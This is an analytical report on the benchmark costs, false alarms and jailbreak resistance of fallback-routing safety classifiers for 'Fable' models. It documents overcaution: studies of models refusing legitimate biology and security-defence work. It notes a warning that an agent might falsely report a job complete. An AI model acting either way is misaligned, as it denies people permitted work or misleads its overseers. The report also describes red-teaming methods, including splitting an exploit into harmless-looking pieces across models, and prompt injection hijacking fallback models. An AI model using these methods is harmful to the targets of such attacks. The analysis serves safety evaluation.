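GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the untouched tasks and on the combined set, which suggests that the diverted tasks were not much harder. Fable's lower pass rate on diverted tasks is therefore more likely due to the change of model. That rate is also close to the 15.8% that Opus alone achieved on the untouched tasks.

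The figures are slightly inconsistent. If 35% of tasks had gone to Opus, the combined pass rate should have been about 21.0%, but a combined rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% did. The evaluators may have counted different sets of tasks. The sample could also be small. The public version of the benchmark has 147 tasks, and if they used it, the difference between 22.8% and 17.6% would amount to fewer than three of the diverted tasks.

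Other tests found no fallbacks. Endor Labs, a security company, gave 200 vulnerability-fixing tasks to Fable 5 and found no safety refusals. Fixing a known flaw is plainly defensive, whereas many of the tasks that the classifiers flag involve finding or exploiting one. A benchmark's subject therefore does not reliably predict its fallback rate.

### What changed in July

Fable 5 returned in July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which let testers rerun the same benchmarks. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports blended scores on two of the company's own tests, one of which, APEX-SWE, covers two kinds of software engineering.

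| Test | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE: connecting software systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| APEX-SWE: diagnosing faults from a running system's records | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| APEX-Agents: professional services work | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Fable's average score across the two parts of APEX-SWE fell from 65.5% to 54.8%. Opus 4.8, its fallback model, scored 45.3%, so Fable's lead shrank from about 20 points to 9.5. Someone who paid double the price of Opus 4.8 to use Fable for this kind of work lost about half of the benefit.

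Mercor's comparison is useful because the classifier was the main known change between the two runs. But Fable already had safeguards in June, so the comparison measures only the additional loss from the July classifier. The total loss compared with an unrestricted model could be higher. The effect was also narrow, since Fable solved 243 of 480 tasks on APEX-Agents with the July classifier, compared with 246 in June.

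BridgeBench, another coding benchmark, reported a far larger fall in its July rerun, with debugging scores dropping from 86.2 to 25.9. It probably counted at least some flagged tasks as failures, which would make 25.9 closer to a strict score. If the scores are percentages of tasks passed, Fable's classifiers must have flagged at least 60% of the tasks. If BridgeBench didn't count any of those as automatic failures, Opus 4.8 must have failed at least 70% of the flagged tasks that Fable used to pass. That would be surprising, since Opus passed about 70% as many of Mercor's tasks as Fable did in June. The rerun is reasonable evidence that the new classifier flagged a lot of harmless debugging, but it is poor evidence of what customers with a fallback lost, for which Mercor's figures are a better guide.

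### The same model with and without the full safeguards

Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so differences in training can't explain a gap between their scores. This makes them close to a controlled experiment on the safeguards. Anthropic has published both scores for only a few benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Model version | Mythos | Fable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 5 | 95.5% | 95.0% | 0.5 |
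| SWE-bench Pro (harder bugs) | 5 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 5 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 5 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (harder command-line work) | 5 | 45% | 42% | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5.1 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 5.2 | 75.3% | 74.6% | 0.7 |

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic also reported that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts fell back to Opus 4.8. Dividing the 3.7-point gap between Mythos and Fable by 20.9% gives an estimate that, for every 100 attempts that fell back, Fable passed about 18 fewer than Mythos would have.

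Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on the same test, 5.3 points below Mythos and only 1.6 below Fable. About a fifth of attempts fell back, but this removed roughly 70% of Mythos's lead. If the figures are accurate, the classifiers flagged the tasks where the stronger model was most useful. Chance could explain some of this, because each model made only 445 attempts and the lead is small.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks and emphasizes areas such as computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and making code run faster on graphics chips. Anthropic ran each task ten times with Mythos 5.1 and 15 times with Fable 5.1. It reports a standard error, a measure of the uncertainty from chance, of 1.6 to 2 points for each score. The 5.1-point gap between the two models is about twice its standard error, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to ten points.

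Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks where "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" intervened, according to a launch-page footnote quoted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026). The blogger concludes that Fable lost the points on work unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic's admission that the safeguards were less precise partly supports this. However, the subjects listed for the benchmark are only its emphasis, and some tasks could still involve techniques that the classifiers are meant to restrict.

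The 0.7-point gap for version 5.2 is too small to distinguish from zero. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench-Science on earlier models, the standard errors were 3.5 to 4.5 points. The result also doesn't show that the safeguards reduce capability less than they did in version 5.1, because the two gaps come from different benchmarks.

### Losses inside the restricted subjects

Most of these benchmarks cover general work, so their averages don't show how much capability is lost by someone who works entirely in a restricted subject. If all of that person's requests fall back, the loss is the full difference in capability between Mythos and the fallback model.

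For biology and chemistry, Anthropic tested both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, the model that answers Fable's flagged questions in these subjects. Mythos did better on seven of ten tests, by an average of 1.4 points across all ten. The six largest differences were:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing errors in laboratory procedures | 70.2% | 61.1% | +9.1 |
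| Analysing where genes are active in a tissue | 77.6% | 72.5% | +5.1 |
| Designing new protein sequences | 46.0% | 42.4% | +3.6 |
| Organic chemistry | 69.2% | 65.7% | +3.5 |
| Extending laboratory procedures | 77.2% | 80.0% | −2.8 |
| Data problems that human experts could not solve | 44.1% | 51.8% | −7.7 |

A biologist who needs help with a failed laboratory procedure could get much worse help from the fallback model, but one analysing difficult data might get a better answer. Changing the fallback model has probably helped. In June, flagged biology questions went to Opus 4.8, which scored 40% on the hard data problems, compared with 46.1% for Mythos 5.

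These comparisons may understate the loss in practice, because Opus 5's own safeguards can block some requests, and tests made up of separate problems may not capture Fable's advantage on long research projects.

In cybersecurity, the loss is larger and mostly deliberate. Anthropic published version 5.2 scores only for Mythos. On a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 81.3%. Flagged cybersecurity requests still go to the much older Opus 4.8, so a Fable user probably loses more than the eight-point difference between them.

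Falling back can also make a product less secure. AI agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. According to paddo's account of the system card for version 5.1, an automated attacker targeted Fable in coding tasks, and 64% of the requests went to a weaker model. Attacks succeeded only on those requests, and not on any of the 2,826 that Fable answered itself. In a separate test of computer use, 21 of 29 successful attacks were on a fallback model.

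These results have the same selection problem as the untouched scores. The classifiers probably flagged the requests that looked most like attacks, leaving Fable with the milder ones. Customers are still at a disadvantage, because the model with weaker defences handled the most suspicious material.

### Why the scores go out of date

A benchmark score normally stays valid for as long as the model is available, but a blended score can go out of date sooner because it also depends on the classifiers and the fallback model, which Anthropic can change without changing Fable. The Terminal-Bench 4.0 result was already out of date when Anthropic published it, because the test used earlier safeguards, according to the footnote.

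Fallback rates on Terminal-Bench 2.1 appear to have fallen as Anthropic narrowed the classifiers. Anthropic reported a rate of 20.9% for Fable 5 in June, and Vals AI found that a fallback model had helped on 23 of 267 tasks (8.6%) with Fable 5.1 in September. The testers used different settings, which may explain some of the difference. Fallbacks still affected Fable 5.1's score, which was 85.0% blended and 79.0% strict.

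A fallback rate can appear to fall because the unit has changed. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 8% of tasks on its index in June. In September, it reported that fallback models had produced about 4% of output tokens, so the rate did not necessarily halve. On ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild a program without seeing its code, Anthropic found that a fallback model completed at least one step in 72% of Fable 5.1's attempts, but under 1% of all steps.

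The benchmarks also change. Artificial Analysis revised its index a week after scoring Fable 5 at 64.9, and the score fell to 60. By September it listed Fable 5 at 62 and Fable 5.1 at 66. Comparing 66 with the original 64.9 would make Fable 5.1 look only about one point better, but the gap on the same version of the index was four points.

Testers can also change how they score flagged tasks between versions. AutomationBench tests whether a model can complete business tasks across many apps. Fable 5 scored about 17% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. But Anthropic notes that Fable 5 got zero on every task where its safeguards intervened, while for Fable 5.1 an Opus model completed those tasks instead. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from this change in scoring.

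## What false alarms cost users, and which users pay

A benchmark can measure how much worse an answer gets after a false alarm, but it leaves out other effects, such as the time users spend rewording requests and the work they give up or take to another company's model. False alarms mostly affect people whose ordinary work resembles a restricted activity, including biologists, security staff and programmers who write login systems.

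### The costs of a single false alarm

Some users quickly notice a weaker answer, as one Codex user reported in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, but others would miss it unless they were told. According to Vaughan, GPT-5.2, the weaker model, also has stricter limits on security topics, so a rerouted security engineer may get a refusal instead of a weaker answer.

An interruption does more damage when an AI agent is doing a long job unattended. Some protein designers now have a language model run a chain of specialised programs that predict structures, design sequences and check the results. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) points out that a refusal at any step ends the whole run. If each of 20 steps had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 64% of runs would stop early. With a working fallback, these runs would finish, although a weaker model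 would do some of the steps.

Appealing takes time and can mean giving up some privacy. In the forum thread *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a customer paying $2,400 a year complained that OpenAI also wanted a government ID and a selfie video. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, another article on Vaughan's blog, reports that some users waited weeks for OpenAI's trusted access programme. It also cites a user who said that false alarms had blocked the verification process itself.

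The direct charges for a false alarm are usually small. At Fable 5.1's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a 100,000-token biology request costs $1 if a classifier stops it before any output, plus the price of the Opus answer. An engineer who earns $100 an hour costs their employer $1 every 36 seconds, so the time lost to a false alarm will often cost more than the tokens.

### Biologists and drug researchers

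Anthropic still warns on its help page for Fable that the models are "not recommended for professional biology research and drug development", even though it narrowed the biology classifier in August. The 85% fall in biology-related fallbacks was an average, and it probably helped students and patients more than professionals, because drug design and molecular design remain restricted. A drug company that buys access to Fable should therefore expect Opus 5 to do much of its core scientific work.

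Weidener and colleagues measured how often earlier models refused this kind of work. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within each set the task stayed the same, but the target changed from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. They sent each request to 19 models five times in May 2026, the month before Fable came out. These are some of the refusal rates:

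| Model | Human proteins | Toxins and controlled organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |

For the human proteins, which included the common cancer drug target EGFR, the four Claude models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. A researcher could therefore get help with the early steps of a project and lose it at the design stage.

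Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many of the harmless requests as Opus 4.6 did. Weidener and colleagues found no matching gain in safety, but their test had little room to detect one, since Opus 4.6 already refused every request in the most dangerous group. Refusing all of those requests is also not clearly right, because they had a plausible research purpose. A protein that binds to a toxin, for example, might be the start of an antidote.

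Almost all the Claude refusals cited safety policy in similar wording, which suggests that they came from a filter rather than the model's own judgement of each request. The researchers did not test Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, which have answered biology questions that Fable's classifiers flagged. But the results for older models suggest that an Opus model may not accept every request those classifiers stop.

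### Security defenders

Anthropic also tells Fable users to expect "high fallback rates" on routine cybersecurity tasks. Models were already refusing defensive work well before Fable.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 requests from a US college competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. The rate varied widely with the task:

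| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The three models date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague, generic advice as a refusal, so the figures don't measure the false alarm rate of Fable's classifiers. But they show how unevenly false alarms can affect people within one profession.

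Requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. But the published rates imply that only about 120 requests contained those words, and that these accounted for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals much better from the overall meaning of a request than from its keywords, so a defender who changed a few words would often still be refused.

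Telling the models that the work was authorised seemed to make them refuse more often. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission or a defensive role, and 11.6% of the others. People may be more likely to mention permission when a request looks risky, which could explain the difference. To check this, the researchers retried the same tasks without the statements, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The size of the effect is uncertain because only an estimated 140 requests included such a statement. The models may have learned to treat claims of permission as a warning sign because attackers often make them.

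A person can at least rephrase a request after a false alarm. Campbell and colleagues warn that an autonomous security agent might be unable to do so, and could report a job as complete while leaving the system exposed. They did not observe this.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran into the problem while responding to an attack in July 2026. An AI agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several of the company's server clusters over a weekend. The company's responders had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted to use AI to reconstruct what the agent had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they started with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight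 model, on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

The commercial models' safeguards blocked the work outright, with no fallback to a weaker model. Hugging Face did not name the providers or say how much time it lost. It said one advantage of the switch was that the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left its own systems. It also said the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

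Randolph Barr, a security chief quoted in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, stressed that the attacker's agent had no restrictions while the defender's tools stopped working. Hugging Face did not know which model the attacker had used. If it was an open-weight model, the commercial safeguards hindered only the defender in this incident, although they may have kept the attacker from using a stronger model. Hugging Face could limit the damage because it had the staff and hardware to run a large model itself. A hospital or a small business under attack would probably find that much harder.

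### Programmers and AI safety researchers

Complaints about Codex show that cybersecurity false alarms can affect ordinary programming. In February 2026, a bug apparently flagged some users by mistake, on top of the false alarms OpenAI already expected from its new monitoring. OpenAI predicted that rerouting would affect only "a very small portion of traffic" and hoped that very few people would need trusted access, but it gave no figures for either. The share of traffic rerouted would also be a poor measure of harm because OpenAI was applying many checks to whole accounts, so a few people could lose the stronger model for everything they did while the overall share stayed low.

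Complaints continued after OpenAI fixed the bug that had apparently caused some of the February flags. By April, users had reported dozens of false alarms on Codex's public issue tracker, according to Vaughan. One user was reorganising the code for a user interface, and another was making an AI model run faster for a data science competition. Other common triggers included login systems, network protocols and code that reads binary files.

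*The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* counts at least ten substantial complaints between April and July from people doing system administration, government software development and maintenance of their own code. In July, a user who defends computer networks complained that the classifiers for GPT-5.6 had made the Codex app "operationally unusable" for that work.

Codex had a separate fault the same month. Its Guardian feature uses an AI model to review a coding agent's proposed actions. On 9 July, OpenAI changed the reviewer's instructions, and it began treating routine uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. OpenAI restored the old instructions on 13 July. The failed uploads interrupted programmers much as a fallback would, but this episode shouldn't be counted as one because Guardian checks actions rather than rerouting requests by subject.

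*Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026) reports that false alarms were still a problem in late August and lists "secrets", "token" and "sync" among the words that seem to cause them. Users can see only that Codex flagged a session, so such lists are guesses about the cause. Campbell and colleagues' results suggest that single words may matter less than users think.

These reports don't give a false alarm rate, because people rarely file a report when a tool works, and ten complaints could mean that a tiny or a substantial share of Codex users are affected. The reports are better evidence of which kinds of work cause trouble, because several people independently described similar problems.

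For AI safety researchers, part of the harm was work they did not attempt. The LessWrong post on Fable's hidden safeguard described researchers who became reluctant to use the model in June. A count of flags doesn't include this lost work, because unsent requests can't be flagged.

### How people react, and whether they leave

Experiments on refusals support the idea that some help is better than none. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) asked 480 people in the United States to imagine an innocent or malicious reason for a question and rate a chatbot's reply. Each person rated eight replies, for 3,840 ratings. The replies ranged from a flat refusal, through a refusal with an explanation, an offer of related information, and a partial answer that covered the topic without usable details, to full help.

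People rated the flat refusal worst, including on whether they would use the chatbot again. The partial answer lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and the other positive measures less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Whether the imagined reason was innocent or malicious made very little difference. How closely the reply matched what people expected mattered most. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reviews other research in which people similarly found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave information or pointed them elsewhere.

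Zheng and colleagues wrote the partial answers in this experiment to seem cooperative while being deliberately vague, with no sign that the chatbot was holding anything back. That makes them more like Fable's original hidden safeguard than a fallback that visibly switches models. Some participants may have liked these answers because they did not realise what was missing. They were also role-playing, often with everyday questions such as a request for classic jokes, and did not depend on the reply for their work. An engineer who later discovered that an answer had left something out might be angrier than if the model had refused.

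There is less evidence about whether false alarms drive customers away. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of Anthropic's interventions. His customers were already interested in using several models, and his company benefits when they do. His remark plausibly reflects dissatisfaction, but it doesn't show how many people left or how many of them would have stayed if the safeguards were better. Hugging Face is a stronger example of work moving to another model, although it moved only one urgent task and had other reasons to welcome the change.

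### Whether a fallback costs less than a refusal

For a single question, a fallback usually leaves the user better off than a refusal. They get an answer without doing anything more, and for simple questions the weaker model's answer may be as good as the stronger model's. If they are not satisfied with it, they can still go elsewhere, as they would have after a refusal.

Fallback has less of an advantage over refusal across a whole conversation, because the Claude apps stay on Opus until the user switches back. Suppose, as an invented figure, that an Opus answer is 90% as useful as a Fable answer. The user then loses a tenth of an answer each time Opus replies, and after ten replies has lost as much as from a single refusal. This assumes that Fable would have answered all the later questions after refusing one. The flagged text could cause more refusals until the user took the time to edit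 it or start again.

A fallback can do more harm than a refusal when the user doesn't realise that the answer is worse. A biologist who gets a flawed laboratory procedure from the weaker model might waste a week on experiments, whereas after a refusal they would have asked a colleague. The notice reduces this risk, but users learn from it only that the model changed, and they still have to judge whether the answer is good enough. Experts can judge this better than beginners, but they are also more likely to ask questions on which the two models differ.

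The fallback loses its advantage if the second model also blocks the request, because the user has waited for two models and still has no answer. This might have happened to Hugging Face's responders if they had used a fallback, since Opus 4.8 has its own cybersecurity safeguards and the logs were full of attack code. A quick, clear refusal from the first model might have been better for them, because they could have moved to GLM-5.2 sooner.

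## How much misuse the safeguards prevent

False alarms and lost capability are easier to justify if the safeguards stop serious misuse. In tests, Fable's cybersecurity safeguards blocked nearly every open request for help with an attack. They also made it much harder for skilled testers to get that help by disguising what they wanted. However, no public test measures how many real attacks the safeguards have prevented.

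The jailbreak tests in Anthropic's system cards for Fable 5 and 5.1 focus on cybersecurity, so they are weak evidence about the biology safeguards.

### Requests with no disguise

Before launch, Anthropic ran Fable 5 on a set of offensive cybersecurity tests. It set the safeguards to block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, which might have completed some of the tasks. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 made no progress on any of the tasks.

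Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in these tests. The result suggests that the classifiers would stop a careless or inexperienced attacker, but it doesn't show how well they would work against a skilled one. Even an attacker who doesn't hide their intent may get Fable to do some preparatory work, since the classifiers took an average of 27 turns to flag attempts at ExploitBench.

An outside partner, which Anthropic did not name, sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning attacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Fable complied with none of them. But a provider can train its classifiers on published jailbreaks, so this result is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop new ones.

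### Attackers who try to get past the safeguards

Anthropic also gave testers a set of offensive tasks, such as exploiting a known flaw or writing ransomware, and asked them to get the model to complete them. It chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually do. If a tester failed, the likely reason was therefore the safeguards rather than a lack of skill in the model. Anthropic published these results in June, along with those of the UK AI Security Institute, which chose its own methods:

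| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable's | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, and two that each worked on one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per attempt | 5% of tasks completed |
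| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable's | Several days on each of two methods | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |

Two other companies, 10a Labs and ALICE, completed none of the tasks they tried.

Most of the "over 1,000 hours" of bug bounty testing cited in Anthropic's launch post was on Opus 4.8, not Fable. The results are still relevant because Anthropic had given Opus the same classifier and a probe trained on the same data. But unlike real attackers, participants could not use the API to automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The private bounty used Fable, but it was brief, and Anthropic's checks on participants limited the number of attempts.

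Anthropic's automated attacker could go back after a block and split a task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both with their normal safeguards, but 5% with Fable 5. This is the clearest evidence that Fable's safeguards are stronger than those on earlier models, because the attacker and the tasks were the same. However, Anthropic built the attacker to help improve its classifiers, so the classifiers may be better at stopping this attacker than at stopping an unfamiliar one.

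The UK AI Security Institute made the most progress. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got Fable to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack in a row, but could not reliably get it to finish a long task. They were still working on this when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned against using these times to compare Fable with other models, because the testers had to adapt their methods to long tasks.

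Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The institute's results are consistent with that, but they suggest a well-funded group working for a few weeks might get further.

Other outside results are mixed. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, found that Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 resisted most automated attacks, and that attacks that adapted to the model's replies worked best. A hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 soon after its release, but Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

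0DIN, a company that runs a bug bounty for AI models, tried jailbreaks it already knew about. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of them worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Hall calls 11 a minimum because testing ended early when Anthropic suspended the model. A working jailbreak doesn't necessarily give an attacker anything dangerous, so these counts are better evidence of improvement between models than of remaining risk.

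### Tests of Fable 5.1

In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 resisted the company's automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, used its own automated attacker to ask 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful information for only two questions, both dual-use.

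Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours, using about 6,500 requests, and never got a complete working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, however, the testers got one by asking Fable for pieces that each looked harmless and using a weaker model for the critical steps.

Anthropic discounts these four because it expects that weaker models could do as well unaided. This is plausible because one of the four involved the well-known Log4Shell flaw. But Anthropic didn't report testing the weaker model alone on the same tasks, which would show whether Fable's pieces helped. The sessions also show that any classifier that sees only one provider's traffic can miss an attack, because neither conversation has to contain all of it.

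### The suspension in June 2026

The safeguards' best-known failure led the US to restrict an AI model through export controls for the first time. Within days of Fable 5's release on 9 June, US officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that researchers at several other companies had also done so.

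On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which it had received only verbal evidence, while the administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, the department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

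Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and concluded that weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight weaker models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models, could write the one demonstration exploit.

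The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day with the stricter classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more ordinary coding. Mercor measured the resulting drop in benchmark scores.

Anthropic lost its two best models for nearly three weeks over a bypass that, by its own account, gave attackers nothing new. When a classifier blocks harmless debugging, a provider gets complaints and perhaps loses some customers, but no government takes its model away. This difference gives providers a strong reason to block more than the risk of misuse alone would justify.

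The new classifier may have been an example of this. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier did more to settle the dispute than to prevent attacks. By September, Anthropic was letting Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, which seems to include much of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

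The government's response also seems inconsistent with an earlier case. In April, according to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, and no export controls followed. Treating Fable more strictly is arguably reasonable, because its underlying model is much better at hacking and officials had to decide before anyone had established what the technique could do. But if officials expect a provider to eliminate jailbreaks, the provider can only keep widening its restrictions. An Axios article that Willison quoted during the suspension listed making Anthropic's models impossible to jailbreak as one way to end the suspension, but noted that perfect resistance may not be achievable.

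### How to score a jailbreak

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic proposes four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
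| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The total determines a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Anthropic found that weaker models could do everything the Amazon technique unlocked. If that is right, the technique would be at level 0.

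This rule focuses on the harm a jailbreak adds, but an early score could be too low because the jailbreak may later enable more. The UK AI Security Institute's testers began with single answers and extended the approach to multi-step attacks in about two days. The draft partly allows for this by letting assessors raise a level, for example when no quick fix exists. They can't lower one, so any error in their judgement will be towards caution.

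CNAS also proposes four criteria, three of which closely resemble Anthropic's. The fourth is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a conversation or a long autonomous task. Anthropic's draft doesn't score depth separately, although depth was the main difference between the institute's first result and its later one. CNAS would have government agencies reproduce and assess each jailbreak. This would help with a conflict of interest, since providers benefit from giving low scores to jailbreaks of their own models.

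In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak at the critical level, the top of its scale, for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. That does not rule out jailbreaks at the level below.

### The fallback model as a weak point

A flag moves the conversation from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, which is easier to misuse. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 57% of tasks with Opus 4.8, and Hall counted eight times as many working jailbreaks for it as for Fable 5. The switch gives malicious users little extra help, because they could have selected Opus 4.8 in the first place.

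In about 720 simulated scenarios, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 without them, because the Opus models it falls back to answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. Anthropic points out that the Opus models are less able to give an attacker meaningful help.

Prompt injection is a bigger concern, because the victim is the user, who chose Fable and may be relying on its stronger defences. Anthropic's September system card has five tests of Fable 5.1 that included fallbacks. These are the results without the extra safeguards designed to detect prompt injection:

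| Test | Share handled by a fallback model | Successful attacks on Fable 5.1 | Successful attacks on a fallback model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed collection of known attacks | 23% | 4 of 5,471 | 1 of 1,653 |
| Coding, older attacker | 95% | 0 of 369 | 9.8% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | About 64% | 0 of 2,826 | Nearly 90% |
| Operating a computer | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Browsing the web | 16% | 8 | 21 |

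The system card confirms paddo's figures, except that the 21 successes out of 29 come from the browsing test, not the computer-use test. The "nearly 90%" is calculated from two figures. With the stronger attacker, 56.87% of all attempts succeeded, and every success was among the roughly 64% of attempts that a fallback model handled.

A likely reason for so many fallbacks is that the cybersecurity classifier can't easily distinguish an attack on the user from an attack by the user. Hidden instructions to steal a password look much like a request for help stealing one. The classifier flags the conversation, and Opus 4.8 takes over a conversation that still contains the hidden instructions. Anthropic says it is working on how its different classifiers interact.

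The design of the tests probably made the older model look worse. Gray Swan trained its coding attackers against earlier Claude models and ran them unchanged on the new ones, while the browsing attacks came from tests on Opus 4.7. Attacks developed against older models should work best on closely related models. In the browsing test, about 17% of attempts that fell back to Opus 4.8 succeeded, compared with about 2% of those that fell back to the newer Opus 5. Fable may also have received milder attacks, since the classifiers determined which ones reached it.

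The fallback increased the risk in only some tests. With the fixed collection of known attacks, the success rate was about 0.06% on the fallback model and 0.07% on Fable 5.1. The attackers in the coding test also had an unusual advantage, because they got 200 attempts at each scenario and had already practiced on the same scenarios. Adding the safeguards against prompt injection cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 56.87% to 12.80%, and in the browsing test the full set of protections stopped every attack.

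Still, blocking the flagged coding requests outright would have stopped every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in those two tests. It would also have interrupted the user's work, often because of text the user had never seen. For an agent with access to private files, that interruption may be better than letting a more vulnerable model continue.

### What an attacker could get elsewhere

A safeguard prevents harm only if the attacker can't get the same help from another model. The first comparison is with Opus 4.8, which handles Fable's flagged cybersecurity requests. The June system card has scores for it and for Mythos 5 without safeguards:

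| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a working exploit for flaws in Firefox | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench, average share of the steps towards an exploit | 78% | 40% |
| Finding a flaw in open-source software and using it to alter memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Reproducing a known vulnerability from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The safeguards therefore withhold a lot of help from someone who wants to turn a flaw into a working attack, but much less from someone who only wants to reproduce a known flaw. This supports blocking exploit development more strictly than ordinary vulnerability research.

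In June, rival models were not an easy substitute for Mythos 5. GPT-5.5 scored 34% on ExploitBench. The UK AI Security Institute judged Mythos 5 better than any publicly available model it had tested at attacking small, poorly secured networks from the inside. The simulated networks in its tests had no active defenders, so Mythos 5 might do worse against a real company. But the comparison supports Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 had abilities attackers could not easily get elsewhere.

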